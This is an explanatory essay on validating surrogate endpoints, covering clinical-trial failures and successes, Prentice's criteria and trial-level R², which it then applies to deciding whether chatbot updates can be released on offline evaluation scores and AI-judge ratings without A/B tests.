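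The confidence interval runs from 1.05 to 2.04, so the true difference could be anything from trivial to a doubling. The comparison is also between different trials, and those that used surrogates may have tested different treatments or had weaker designs. Still, larger effects on surrogates are what one would expect, since a drug usually acts more directly on a blood measurement than on survival. A company that sees a large improvement in a surrogate should probably expect a smaller improvement in the target outcome, even when the surrogate is good.

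### Surrogates that held

Blood pressure has some of the strongest evidence of any surrogate. Fleming and Powers describe an analysis that an FDA advisory committee considered in June 2005. It showed that across large trials, the further one treatment lowered systolic blood pressure relative to the other, the more it generally reduced major cardiovascular events.

The studies behind this work included about 500,000 patients. So many were needed partly because researchers examined five classes of drug separately: low-dose diuretics, beta-blockers, ACE inhibitors, calcium channel blockers and angiotensin II receptor blockers. These drugs lower blood pressure in different ways, and any of them might have had its own harmful effect. Even with all this evidence, a drug's effect on blood pressure was a very good guide only to its effect on stroke. It was a weaker guide to the effect on heart attacks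 and deaths, and a poor guide to the effect on heart failure.

HIV causes AIDS, so there is a strong biological reason to expect that suppressing viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, will help patients. By the end of the 1990s the FDA was accepting viral load as a basis for full approval of HIV drugs, after pooled trial data showed that treatments that reduced the virus more also did more to delay AIDS and death. Fleming and Powers more cautiously describe viral load as reasonably likely to predict benefit, one level below a validated surrogate, and only in some treatment settings and when the reduction is large and lasting. A drug that suppresses the virus for a few weeks before resistance develops might do patients little good.

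Many patients receive chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery to kill any remaining cancer cells. Trials of these treatments used to compare survival after five years. A close surrogate for that outcome is recurrence or death within three years. Researchers tested it by pooling the records of 20,898 patients from 18 randomized trials of regimens based on the drug fluorouracil. A regimen's effect on the surrogate closely predicted its effect on five-year survival, so later trials could finish about two years sooner.

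This success is partly unsurprising, because the surrogate counts deaths as well as recurrences, and a patient whose colon cancer returns often dies of it. Fleming and Powers limit their endorsement to fluorouracil-based regimens. A new type of drug might delay recurrence but cause fatal side effects years later, and better treatments for recurrent cancer could make recurrence a weaker predictor of death.

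Two results from November 2026 show how much the type of evidence behind a surrogate matters. Inclisiran, a drug that lowers LDL cholesterol, reduced major cardiovascular events compared with placebo when added to standard treatment, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026). The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, by an average of 78% but did not change the time to a heart attack, stroke, urgent artery procedure or cardiovascular death. That trial lasted seven years and involved more than 8,300 adults with cardiovascular disease.

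Before these results, both LDL and lipoprotein(a) looked like causes of heart disease. Genetic studies had long pointed to lipoprotein(a), but the evidence for LDL was stronger. Kausik Ray, a professor of public health at Imperial College London, explained in an interview with Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, that treatments that lower LDL through five different biological pathways had already reduced cardiovascular events. This makes it less likely that each treatment works through some other effect that happens to accompany the fall in LDL. Pelacarsen was the first drug aimed at lipoprotein(a) to reach an outcome trial, so lipoprotein(a) had no such record.

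Ray uses the same reasoning to defend enlicitide, an LDL-lowering pill that regulators approved in July 2026 before any trial had measured its effect on heart attacks. He expects the benefit to depend on how far LDL falls. This is still a prediction, but a much safer one than the prediction about torcetrapib, because enlicitide blocks the same protein as some injectable drugs with proven benefits. A new molecule can still have side effects that the older drugs lack.

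### A benefit that the surrogates missed

All the failures so far were false positives, in which the surrogate improved but patients did not benefit. A surrogate can also miss a real benefit. Chronic granulomatous disease is an inherited disorder in which white blood cells cannot properly kill certain bacteria and fungi, so patients, many of them children, get repeated serious infections. When researchers planned a trial of interferon gamma, a protein that stimulates the immune system, they seriously considered judging the drug by two laboratory measurements. One was how well patients' cells killed bacteria, and the other was the cells' production of superoxide, a chemical they use to kill bacteria.

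Either measurement would have allowed a smaller and quicker trial, but the researchers counted infections instead. Fleming and Powers report that interferon gamma cut the rate of recurrent serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on either laboratory measurement. If the researchers had relied on the surrogates, they would probably have concluded that the drug didn't work, and patients would have gone without a very effective treatment. Presumably the drug helped the immune system in some way that neither test captured.

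Beta-blockers may be a milder example of a surrogate endpoint missing a benefit. Maloney notes that they improved survival in heart attack patients with ventricular arrhythmias, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats. A doctor who ranked heart drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats could have preferred flecainide, which increased deaths, to a beta-blocker.

False negatives are harder to discover than false positives. Once a drug is on sale, someone may eventually count the deaths among people who take it. But if a company abandons a drug because a surrogate did not improve, there are usually no further patients to study. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how many useful treatments were abandoned this way.

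### Four ways a surrogate can mislead

Fleming and Powers explain these failures by how the disease, the treatment, the surrogate and the target outcome are causally connected. Their scheme builds on an earlier paper by Fleming and DeMets, *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), known for the remark that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". There are four main possibilities, and several can apply to the same treatment.

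**The surrogate is off the causal path.** A surrogate can track an outcome because a third factor affects both. Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to pass the virus to their babies if they have a low count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. But Fleming and Powers argue that a drug given late in pregnancy to raise the CD4 count would not protect the baby, because a large amount of virus in the mother's blood causes both the low count and the infection. HDL cholesterol is probably another example. People with high HDL have healthier hearts, but drugs that raise it have not improved heart health. Similarly, people might use a chatbot more regularly because their lives are going well, in which case an update that increased regular use would not improve users' lives.

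**A surrogate may capture only some of the ways a treatment affects the target outcome.** In a Swedish trial of whooping cough vaccines, one vaccine prevented 85% of cases and another prevented 58%, but the less effective vaccine produced the stronger response in two leading antibody measurements. Fleming and Powers think the most likely explanation is that the better vaccine also provoked immune responses to other parts of the bacterium, which those two measurements left out. Anyone who chose between the vaccines on the antibody results would have picked the worse one. Similarly, users' ratings might capture how comforting a chatbot's replies are but not how useful its advice turns out to be, so the less helpful of two versions could get the higher ratings.

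**The effect has the wrong size or duration.** A surrogate can be on the main causal path and still mislead if the treatment changes it too little, too late or too briefly. Ninety minutes after treatment for a heart attack, blood was flowing normally through the blocked artery in 60% of patients on the clot-dissolving drug reteplase and 45% of those on another, alteplase. But in a later trial of 15,000 patients, 30-day death rates were similar, at 7.43% on reteplase and 7.22% on alteplase. Researchers then reexamined the earlier data and found that alteplase had been ahead at 30 minutes, with normal flow in 39% of patients compared with 27% on reteplase. Early blood flow may have mattered more for survival than flow at 90 minutes.

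Pelacarsen may belong here too. Ray still believes that lipoprotein(a) causes heart disease and suggests that patients might need treatment earlier, for longer or only if their levels are very high. He may be right, but people could defend almost any surrogate this way after a failed trial, and only another trial can test the explanation. By analogy, an update might make users feel better during a seven-day A/B test but have no effect, or the opposite effect, after three months.

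**The treatment also acts by a route that the surrogate misses.** This is the most likely explanation for the CAST result. Flecainide suppresses extra heartbeats by slowing electrical signals in the heart. Karakasis and colleagues explain that in heart tissue short of blood, the slowed signals can circle back and trigger a beat too early, which can set off a dangerous arrhythmia. The CAST investigators described the mechanism as unknown in 1991, so this account is plausible but unproven.

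A surrogate can correlate with survival even when giving more of a drug to raise it does harm, as a trial in 1,233 patients with kidney failure shows. These patients often have anemia, which doctors measure by the hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells. One group received a standard dose of epoetin, a drug that raises the hematocrit, and the other received a high dose. Across both groups, a hematocrit 10 points higher was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. Yet the high dose raised the hematocrit and also increased the rate of death or heart attack by about 30%, partly by making blood clots more likely.

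A surrogate's past success with one kind of treatment offers limited protection against this problem. Fleming and Powers point out that the success of cholesterol measurements as surrogates for statins encouraged people to trust them for torcetrapib, which affected blood pressure and hormones in ways that statins did not. Trials that use surrogates also tend to be small and short, which is their main advantage but gives investigators less chance to notice an unexpected harm. By analogy, an update could bring users back by answering their questions better but also lead them to confide less in their friends, which a usage log would not record.

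## Statistical criteria for accepting a surrogate endpoint

In most of these cases, researchers learned that a surrogate had misled them only after counting deaths, heart attacks or infections, which a surrogate is supposed to make unnecessary. Statisticians have therefore tried to specify what evidence would justify relying on a surrogate before anyone knows the target outcome. The earliest formal criteria, from 1989, required the surrogate to account for a treatment's entire effect on the target outcome. In most later work, statisticians assess how well past treatments' effects on the surrogate predicted their effects on the target outcome.

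### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice defined a surrogate as a measurement that gives the right answer about whether a treatment has any effect on the target outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, put the definition in symbols. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the target outcome, and let f(T | Z) be the distribution of T among people who receive treatment Z. Then S is a surrogate for T if

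f(S | Z) = f(S) exactly when f(T | Z) = f(T)

In words, the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the target outcome unchanged. Checking this directly would take many experiments that measured both, and chance would make some of them disagree even for a perfect surrogate. Prentice therefore proposed four conditions that researchers can examine in a single set of data:

- The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
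- The treatment affects the target outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
- The surrogate predicts the target outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
- The surrogate captures the treatment's full effect on the target outcome: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

Full mediation, the last condition on the list, is the most demanding. It means that anyone who knows a patient's surrogate value learns nothing more about the patient's prospects from hearing which treatment the patient received. If it holds, then

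f(T | Z) = ∫ f(T | S) f(S | Z) dS

The treatment Z appears on the right-hand side only in the term for the surrogate, so it can change the target outcome only by changing the surrogate. Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making* that Prentice was working with survival times and stated the condition for the hazard rate, the risk of death at each moment among people still alive.

Predicting the target outcome is not enough to make a measure an acceptable surrogate. Fleming and Powers point out that in the epoetin trial, patients with a higher hematocrit did better on either dose, yet the high dose did harm.

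### Why one trial cannot establish full mediation

The obvious test is to predict the target outcome from the surrogate and the treatment together, and see whether the treatment still makes a difference. If the remaining effect is not statistically significant, the surrogate may have captured the whole effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect the rest. A surrogate therefore passes this test more easily in a small trial than in a large one. Most treatments probably also have some minor effect that bypasses the surrogate, so with enough data the test would reject even a useful surrogate.

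In 1992, Laurence Freedman and colleagues suggested estimating how much of the effect the surrogate explains:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect remaining after adjusting for the surrogate ÷ total effect)

Buyse and colleagues tried this on two large trials of adding a third drug to chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died, and the target outcome was survival, both on a logarithmic scale. The total effect on survival was 0.149 and the remaining effect was −0.051, so the surrogate "explained" 134% of the effect, with a confidence interval from 73% to 195%, even though a true proportion can't exceed 100%. In a smaller trial for an eye disease, the estimate was 61%, with an interval from −19% to 141%, which is compatible with the surrogate explaining none of the effect or all of it.

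Confounding is another problem. Investigators randomize the treatment but not the surrogate, which they measure afterward, so other factors can affect both the surrogate and the target outcome, as Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) note in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. Suppose two patients' tumors both progress after six months, but only one patient was taking a drug that delays progression. That patient probably had the more aggressive tumor to begin with, and so may die sooner. Comparing patients with equal surrogate values can therefore make a good drug look harmful. This may be why the remaining effect in the ovarian cancer trials was negative, although it was small enough to be due to chance.

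Finally, Prentice's conditions require a detectable effect on the target outcome. The effect on survival in the two ovarian cancer trials fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.079), so the surrogate strictly did not meet them. Once a trial has shown that a treatment prolongs survival, a surrogate is useful only for judging later treatments, and a single trial provides little evidence about whether it would work for those.

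One alternative, principal stratification, groups people by what their surrogate value would be under each treatment. If a drug changes the target outcome in people whose surrogate it would leave unchanged, the surrogate misses part of the drug's effect. This approach avoids comparing unlike patients, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug, so researchers must rely on assumptions. In *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, Buyse (2011) called the approach elegant but wrote that it had not yet led to convincing applications.

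### Comparing effects across many trials

Buyse and colleagues proposed using a collection of randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and the target outcome. Their method has two stages. For each trial i, the analyst first fits two equations to the patients' results:

S = mᵢ + αᵢZ + e

T = nᵢ + βᵢZ + u

Z is 1 for patients who received the treatment and 0 for the others. The effect of the treatment is αᵢ on the surrogate and βᵢ on the target outcome, while e and u are the differences between individual patients that neither the trial nor the treatment explains. In the second stage, the analyst compares the values of αᵢ and βᵢ across trials. This produces two measures, each between 0 and 1:

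individual-level R² = (correlation between e and u across patients)²

trial-level R² = (correlation between αᵢ and βᵢ across trials)²

Individual-level association measures how strongly better surrogate values are associated with better target outcomes across people. Trial-level association measures how well an intervention's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the target outcome, across many interventions. A doctor telling a patient what to expect needs the individual-level association, whereas someone deciding whether to approve a new treatment needs the trial-level association. Neither measure requires the treatment to have a significant effect on average.

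Buyse and colleagues applied the method to all four available trials of the ovarian cancer treatment and to the trial for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. Four trials were too few, so they treated each hospital in the two larger ones as a separate small trial. They did the same with the hospitals in the eye trial.

| | Ovarian cancer | Macular degeneration |
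|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | time to progression or death | change in vision after 6 months |
| Target outcome | survival | change in vision after 1 year |
| Units compared | 50 | 36 |
| Individual-level R² | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Trial-level R² | 0.94 | 0.69 |

"The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments" (Buyse et al., 2000) accepted time to progression as a surrogate for survival but rejected vision at six months as a surrogate for vision at one year. The second result shows that a measurement can fail as a surrogate even for the same measurement taken in the same people six months later.

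The trial-level figures are somewhat suspect because some hospitals contributed only two patients. In such a small unit, one unusually healthy patient in the treated group raises the apparent effect on both the surrogate and the target outcome, which makes the two effects look more closely related than they are. For ovarian cancer, a model that separates this noise from real differences between units gave a similar trial-level R² of 0.95, but with a standard error nearly six times as large.

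Even when the trial-level R² is high, predictions from a surrogate can be imprecise. In one of the smaller ovarian cancer trials, with 274 patients, the added drug lengthened the typical time to progression by about 28%. The relationship in the two larger trials predicted that survival would be about 19% longer, and it turned out to be about 15% longer. The prediction was close, but its margin of error ran from roughly 8% shorter survival to 53% longer. The surrogate also saved little time, since most patients died within a year of progression.

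### How the two associations can come apart

A surrogate can have a strong individual-level association and no trial-level association, as an invented example shows. Suppose a blood measurement and length of life both depend on general health, which varies greatly from person to person. Three drugs raise the blood measurement by 1, 2 and 3 points without improving anyone's general health. They change average survival by +1, −2 and +1 months through unrelated effects. In all three trials, people with higher measurements live longer, so the individual-level R² is high. But the correlation between the drugs' effects on the measurement and their effects on survival is zero, so knowing that a fourth drug raises the measurement by 4 points would not help predict its effect on survival.

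Checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that stop tumors from switching off the immune system, are a real example of a similar pattern. In *Validation of Progression-Free Survival Rate at 6 Months and Objective Response*, Kok, Cho and colleagues (2020) pooled 60 randomized trials of these drugs. Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies. Across 63 groups of patients taking the drugs, the share alive without progression at six months correlated strongly (0.83) with the share alive at one year. But the drugs' effects on progression-free survival, relative to the comparison treatments, had a correlation of only 0.54 with their effects on overall survival.

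The 0.83 comes from comparing groups of patients, so it is not strictly an individual-level association. The gap probably has a similar cause, though, since patients with a less aggressive cancer tend to do better on both measures whatever the drug does. Kok and colleagues offer another explanation, that the comparison groups received anything from chemotherapy to a placebo. Either way, a doctor could use six-month results to estimate how a group of patients would fare, but a regulator could not safely use them to estimate how much the drug had helped.

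### How large an effect is large enough

There is no agreed minimum for the trial-level R². *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care counts a correlation of at least 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72) as high. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (Belin, Tan and colleagues, 2020), a review of cancer surrogates, used a threshold of 0.6. Vision at six months, with an R² of 0.69, would meet the review's threshold but not the German one.

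A cutoff of this kind also doesn't account for the size of the new treatment's effect. The surrogate threshold effect does, because it is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the target outcome with a stated confidence. To find it, the analyst fits a line to the past trials' results, adds a prediction interval, and locates the point where the lower end of the interval reaches zero. Suppose each one-point improvement in a surrogate predicts a half-point improvement in the target outcome, and the 95% prediction interval extends one point in either direction. A treatment that improves the surrogate by 1 point then has a predicted benefit of 0.5, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.5, so it might be harmful. The threshold is 2 points, where the interval runs from 0 to 2. If better evidence halved the width of the interval, the threshold would fall to 1 point.

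The size of the effect matters even when the correlation is high. Suppose that past treatments' effects on the surrogate and the target outcome follow a bell curve, average zero on both, and have a correlation of 0.85, just enough to meet the German standard. About 18% of the treatments that improve the surrogate will then make the target outcome worse. Most of these have small effects on the surrogate. If a treatment's effect on the surrogate is one standard deviation above zero, the chance of harm is about 5%, and at two standard deviations it is below 0.1%. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe methods for calculating this risk from real trials. They show that a weakly correlated surrogate can sometimes be safe to use if the treatments being studied usually have large benefits on both measures.

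These calculations assume that the new treatment resembles the past ones.

### The surrogate paradox in numbers

CAST was probably a surrogate paradox caused by a harmful effect that the surrogate did not capture. The paradox can also occur when a treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, if people differ in how they respond. For example, a treatment might be given to 100 people. In 80 of them, it raises the surrogate by 1, but the surrogate has no effect on their outcome. In the other 20, it lowers the surrogate by 1, and each unit of the surrogate adds 1 unit to the outcome.

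| Group | Treatment's effect on the surrogate | Effect of one unit of the surrogate on the outcome | Treatment's effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 people | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 people | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average of all 100 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The treatment benefits nobody and lowers the average outcome by 0.2, even though it improves the surrogate on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6) and raising the surrogate improves the outcome on average (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = +0.2 per unit). Multiplying these two averages would wrongly predict a benefit of 0.12, because the surrogate improved only in people whose outcome did not depend on it.

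The harm also depends on who receives the treatment. If the vulnerable group made up 40% of people, the surrogate would still improve by 0.2 on average, but the average loss would double to 0.4. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the risk separately for different kinds of patients, which works only if researchers have recorded the characteristic that distinguishes them. They also cite an analysis in which the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele favored meta-analysis for assessing the risk of a paradox. A meta-analysis uses the measured effect on the outcome in each past trial, so it does not depend on multiplying averages.

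### Two scales for grading the evidence

Statistical results are only part of the case for a surrogate, and two scales help people judge the whole case. Fleming and Powers's scale grades endpoints, while Ciani and colleagues' scale grades the evidence behind a surrogate. The second scale is now widely used by agencies that advise health systems on which treatments to pay for. Level 1 is best on both scales.

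| Level | Scale for endpoints | Scale for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or a painful fracture | Randomized trials show that effects on the surrogate go with effects on the target outcome |
| 2 | A validated surrogate, such as blood pressure for several classes of drug | Patients with better surrogate values have better target outcomes |
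| 3 | A surrogate reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as a large effect on progression-free survival in some solid tumors | A link between the surrogate and the target outcome is biologically plausible |
| 4 | A measure of biological activity that correlates with the outcome, such as the CD4 count in HIV | (none) |

The level numbers on the two scales do not match. Fleming and Powers put a validated surrogate at level 2, but it generally needs the randomized evidence that Ciani and colleagues put at level 1. Fleming and Powers also ask for strong evidence that any unintended harms of the treatment are acceptable before anyone relies on a validated surrogate.

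*The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints* applies both scales to drugs that European regulators approved through expedited routes between 2011 and 2018. Two of them, bedaquiline and delamanid, treat tuberculosis that resists the usual medicines. Their trials measured whether bacteria had disappeared from patients' sputum within two months. This measure predicts relapse well in ordinary tuberculosis, but there were no data on its reliability in resistant tuberculosis, so it received level 3 on both scales.

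### Why validity belongs to a class of treatment

Fleming and Powers's definition of a validated surrogate applies to a specific disease and class of treatment, because a measure that suits one class may not suit another. Doctors had long used tumor shrinkage and progression-free survival to judge chemotherapy, which attacks cancer cells directly. Checkpoint inhibitors work through the immune system, so their effects can take longer to appear, and a tumor may seem to grow before it shrinks.

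DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, discuss a 2018 analysis of 24 randomized trials of these drugs. Effects on overall survival had a correlation of 0.57 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89) with effects on tumor response, meaning how many patients' tumors shrank, and 0.42 (0.04 to 0.81) with effects on progression-free survival. The corresponding R² values are about 0.32 and 0.18, far below any of the usual cutoffs. The intervals are wide, but the analysis gave no good reason to trust the two measures for these drugs on the basis of their record with chemotherapy.

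A larger analysis suggests that even "checkpoint inhibitors" may be too broad a class to assess a surrogate in. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in randomized clinical trials* (Sala, Pagan and colleagues, 2024) combined 61 trials with 36,034 patients. The trial-level R² between progression-free survival and overall survival was 0.38 across all the trials, but 0.74 for checkpoint inhibitors given with chemotherapy and 0.58 for checkpoint inhibitors alone. For other combinations, none of the surrogate measures tested had an R² above 0.22.

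The direction of the error also depended on whether the drugs were given alone or with chemotherapy. Alone, they reduced the rate of death by 23% but the rate of progression or death by only 14%, so the surrogate understated the benefit. With chemotherapy, they reduced these rates by 22% and 32%, so the surrogate overstated it. A regulator who applied one conversion rule to both kinds of treatment would have underestimated the benefit of the first and overestimated that of the second.

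Sala and colleagues' very low figures for other combinations are less certain than they look. They come from only 15 comparisons, which had fairly similar effects on survival. When there is little variation to predict, R² tends to be low even if the surrogate works reasonably well. More generally, defining a class narrowly makes past treatments more likely to resemble the new one, but leaves fewer trials for estimating the relationship.

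Other surrogates have similar limits. Taylor and colleagues note that LDL cholesterol predicts cardiovascular deaths well for statins but apparently less well for fibrates, an older class of cholesterol drug. DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate validated for one drug may not be valid even for another in the same class if the new drug has its own unintended effects.

### How often practice meets the criteria

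More than half of new drug approvals in the United States and Europe are based on surrogate endpoints, according to reviews cited by Taylor and colleagues. The FDA publishes a table of surrogates that companies may use as main endpoints in trials. In 2024, Joshua Wallach and colleagues published a JAMA review of the evidence for 37 of these surrogates, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. They looked for meta-analyses comparing treatments' effects on the surrogate with their effects on a clinical outcome. They found none for 22 of the 37 (59%), as Jordan (2024) reports in *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints*. Few of the other 15 had strong evidence.

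A missing meta-analysis does not show that a marker is bad, and the FDA may have relied on unpublished data. But doctors and patients cannot check this. Wallach recommended that the FDA add a summary of the evidence to its table or state that no studies exist.

Researchers who test surrogates sometimes draw conclusions their results don't support. Belin and colleagues found 91 studies of progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival. Of the 47 that concluded it was a good surrogate, 24 reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 had no quantitative result that supported the conclusion. Only 11 of the 91 studies examined both the individual-level and the trial-level association.

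### The case against strict criteria

One reply to these findings is that the criteria are too strict. Buyse argues that Prentice's definition may have led to "excessively pessimistic views" about whether any measurement could qualify. A surrogate that captured 90% of a treatment's benefit would fail the standard of full mediation despite being very useful, and rejecting it would make patients wait for longer trials.

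Chronic kidney disease, for example, can take 10 to 20 years to cause kidney failure, so trials in early-stage patients cannot realistically wait for that outcome. Researchers instead measure how quickly the kidneys' filtering rate declines. In an analysis of 66 randomized trials described by Taylor and colleagues, the trial-level R² for this measure over three years was 0.97, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.00. Slowing the annual decline by an extra 0.75 milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size, was associated with a 23% lower rate of the target outcome. American and European regulators now accept the measure.

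This shows that a surrogate can meet a demanding trial-level standard. But the target outcome in these trials included a very low filtering rate as well as dialysis and transplants, so some of the agreement came from how the outcome was defined. Meeting the standard also required dozens of trials that had measured both outcomes.

Regulators consider biology as well as statistics. According to *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, the International Conference on Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, judges the strength of a surrogate by its biological plausibility, its ability to predict the outcome in patients, and evidence from trials. Mechanism is especially informative in kidney disease, because a patient cannot reach kidney failure without losing filtering capacity. It also helps explain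 why another common measure, protein in the urine, should work only for some kidney diseases and treatments.

Biological reasoning was also the main argument for suppressing extra heartbeats, so a plausible mechanism can't replace trial evidence. DeMets and colleagues want both a mechanism and trial evidence, since scientists never fully understand a disease and past trials can reveal unexpected effects. Mechanism is more persuasive when it extends a result that trials have established, as with enlicitide. If no past trials have measured both the surrogate and the target outcome, researchers can still study mechanism and individual-level association, but they cannot estimate a trial-level R² or a surrogate threshold effect.

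## Applying the criteria to model updates

Companies that update chatbots often have records of the offline scores and A/B results of past changes, the kind of data a trial-level analysis needs. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, adapts the medical methods to such records. The surrogate is an offline evaluation score, and the target outcome is whatever the company measures in its A/B tests. The method applies to any product built on a language model.

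### Treating each past update as a trial

A team needs to know how much each past update changed the offline evaluation score and how much it changed the outcome in an A/B test. If the trial-level association between these two effects is strong, the team can use a new update's effect on the score to predict its effect on the outcome before any user sees the update.

Teams usually validate an offline evaluation by checking whether an AI judge agrees with people about individual replies, or whether a benchmark ranks different models as people would. Schultzberg points out that neither check shows whether a change in the score predicts a change in the outcome. Even Prentice's full mediation, in which the score captures an update's whole effect on the outcome, would not show this. In one constructed case, every update meets that condition, but a higher score improves the outcome for half the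 updates and worsens it for the other half. A team that knew only that a new update had raised the score would have a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether it improved the outcome.

Once a team has estimated the relationship, it can calculate two risks for a new update with an observed score gain of x:

risk of a wrong release = P(true effect on the outcome ≤ 0, given x)

risk of a wrong rejection = P(true effect on the outcome > 0, given x)

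The team chooses the highest risk of a wrong decision it will accept, such as 10%. It releases the update if the risk of a wrong release is within that limit, rejects it if the risk of a wrong rejection is within the limit, and otherwise runs an A/B test. The smallest score gain that permits release is called the surrogate threshold effect.

All of this assumes that the new update comes from the same class as the past ones, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper.

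### A worked example

Schultzberg illustrates the rule with invented figures for an AI agent that handles customer support. In the offline evaluation, a judge decides whether each sampled reply resolves the customer's request correctly. The A/B test measures the share of requests that the agent resolves without passing the customer to a human or hearing from them again within seven days.

In the team's log of 200 past updates, the true effects on the evaluation average 0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2. The true effects on the resolution rate average 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The trial-level R² between the two true effects is 0.6.

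The team sees only estimates of these effects, with a standard error of 1 point for the evaluation and 0.3 points for the A/B test. These errors add variation to both sets of estimates without adding anything to the relationship between them. In terms of variances, the R² in the raw log is therefore

0.6 × 4/(4 + 1) × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

Teams usually know roughly how large their measurement errors are, so they can subtract the error variances and recover an estimate close to 0.6. A team that relied on the uncorrected 0.24 might discard a useful evaluation.

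With the corrected figures, the predicted effect on the resolution rate is

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

True effects scatter around this prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. A score gain of 2.94 points predicts a rise of 0.28 points in the resolution rate. That is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, which leaves a 10% chance that the update does not help. The team therefore sets the release threshold at a gain of 2.94 points. It rejects an update if its score falls by 3.02 points or more. With these thresholds, the team releases 14% of updates and rejects 6% without an A/B test, and tests the remaining 80%.

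The 10% risk applies to an update exactly at the threshold. Larger gains are safer, and only about 5% of all released updates fail to improve the resolution rate. The results depend heavily on how good the evaluation is:

| True R² | Score gain needed for release | Released | Rejected | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | under 1% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
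| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even at an R² of 0.9, which few medical surrogates have reached, the team would have to test more than half of its updates. A more precise evaluation also helps. With an R² of 0.6, halving its standard error lowers the release threshold to 2.36 points, and doubling it raises the threshold to 5.18.

These thresholds assume that the team knows the true relationship and that effects follow a bell curve. In Schultzberg's simulations with a 5% risk limit, rules estimated from 200 past updates made wrong releases 3% of the time on average, but 13% of those rules exceeded the limit. A hidden subgroup is more dangerous. When one update in five came from a group with a weaker relationship, a rule with a 10% limit made wrong releases 26% of the time.

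Many real logs are also incomplete, because companies often run A/B tests only on candidates that have already done well offline, as OpenAI did when it chose the GPT-4o update. This filtering can make the evaluation look better than it is. In an example of Schultzberg's, the noise correction subtracts more variation than the filtered log contains, and a true R² of 0.6 appears as 1. The team can correct for this if it knows which rule it used to filter the candidates.

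### AI judges that misread the new version

Adding test questions reduces random error but not an AI judge's systematic error. If the judge passes 90% of good replies and fails 95% of bad ones, and is equally accurate on both versions, every measured gain will be 15% smaller than the true gain. This does not lower the R².

Now suppose an update raises the true share of good replies from 63% to 65%, but the judge recognizes only 87% of the new version's good replies. The measured pass rates are

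old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A true gain of 2.0 points now looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Adding more questions would make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The error can also favor the new version, since AI judges tend to prefer text like their own. This is a particular concern for chatbot updates that change tone or style. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written answers with 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. When asked for more engaging answers, AI models added explicit reasoning, whereas people's votes correlated more with emotional appeal and memorable wording. An AI judge that also favors explicit reasoning could overrate an update that users found dull.

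To look for this problem, a team can have people grade samples of replies from both versions, then compare the judge's accuracy on each.

### Why unlike updates need separate analyses

Schultzberg shows that combining prompt changes, new search tools and whole new models in one analysis can create a relationship where none exists. A team with few past updates will be tempted to combine them anyway. Suppose minor prompt changes lower both the score and the outcome by 3 units on average, while new models raise both by 3 units. Within each group, effects vary around the average with a variance of 1, and the effect on the score is uncorrelated with the effect on the outcome. In the combined data, both variances are 10 and the covariance is 9, so R² = 9²/(10 × 10) = 0.81. Despite this high R², the team can use the score only to distinguish new models from prompt changes, which it could already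 do, and not to choose between two prompts.

Meta encountered a related problem. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 experiments, with 489 comparisons between versions of a deployed assistant. The offline score came from a classifier that predicts whether a user will return within six hours, and the outcome was engagement over seven days. In one batch of experiments, the model with the higher score had lower engagement in all 22 comparisons between models from different capability tiers.

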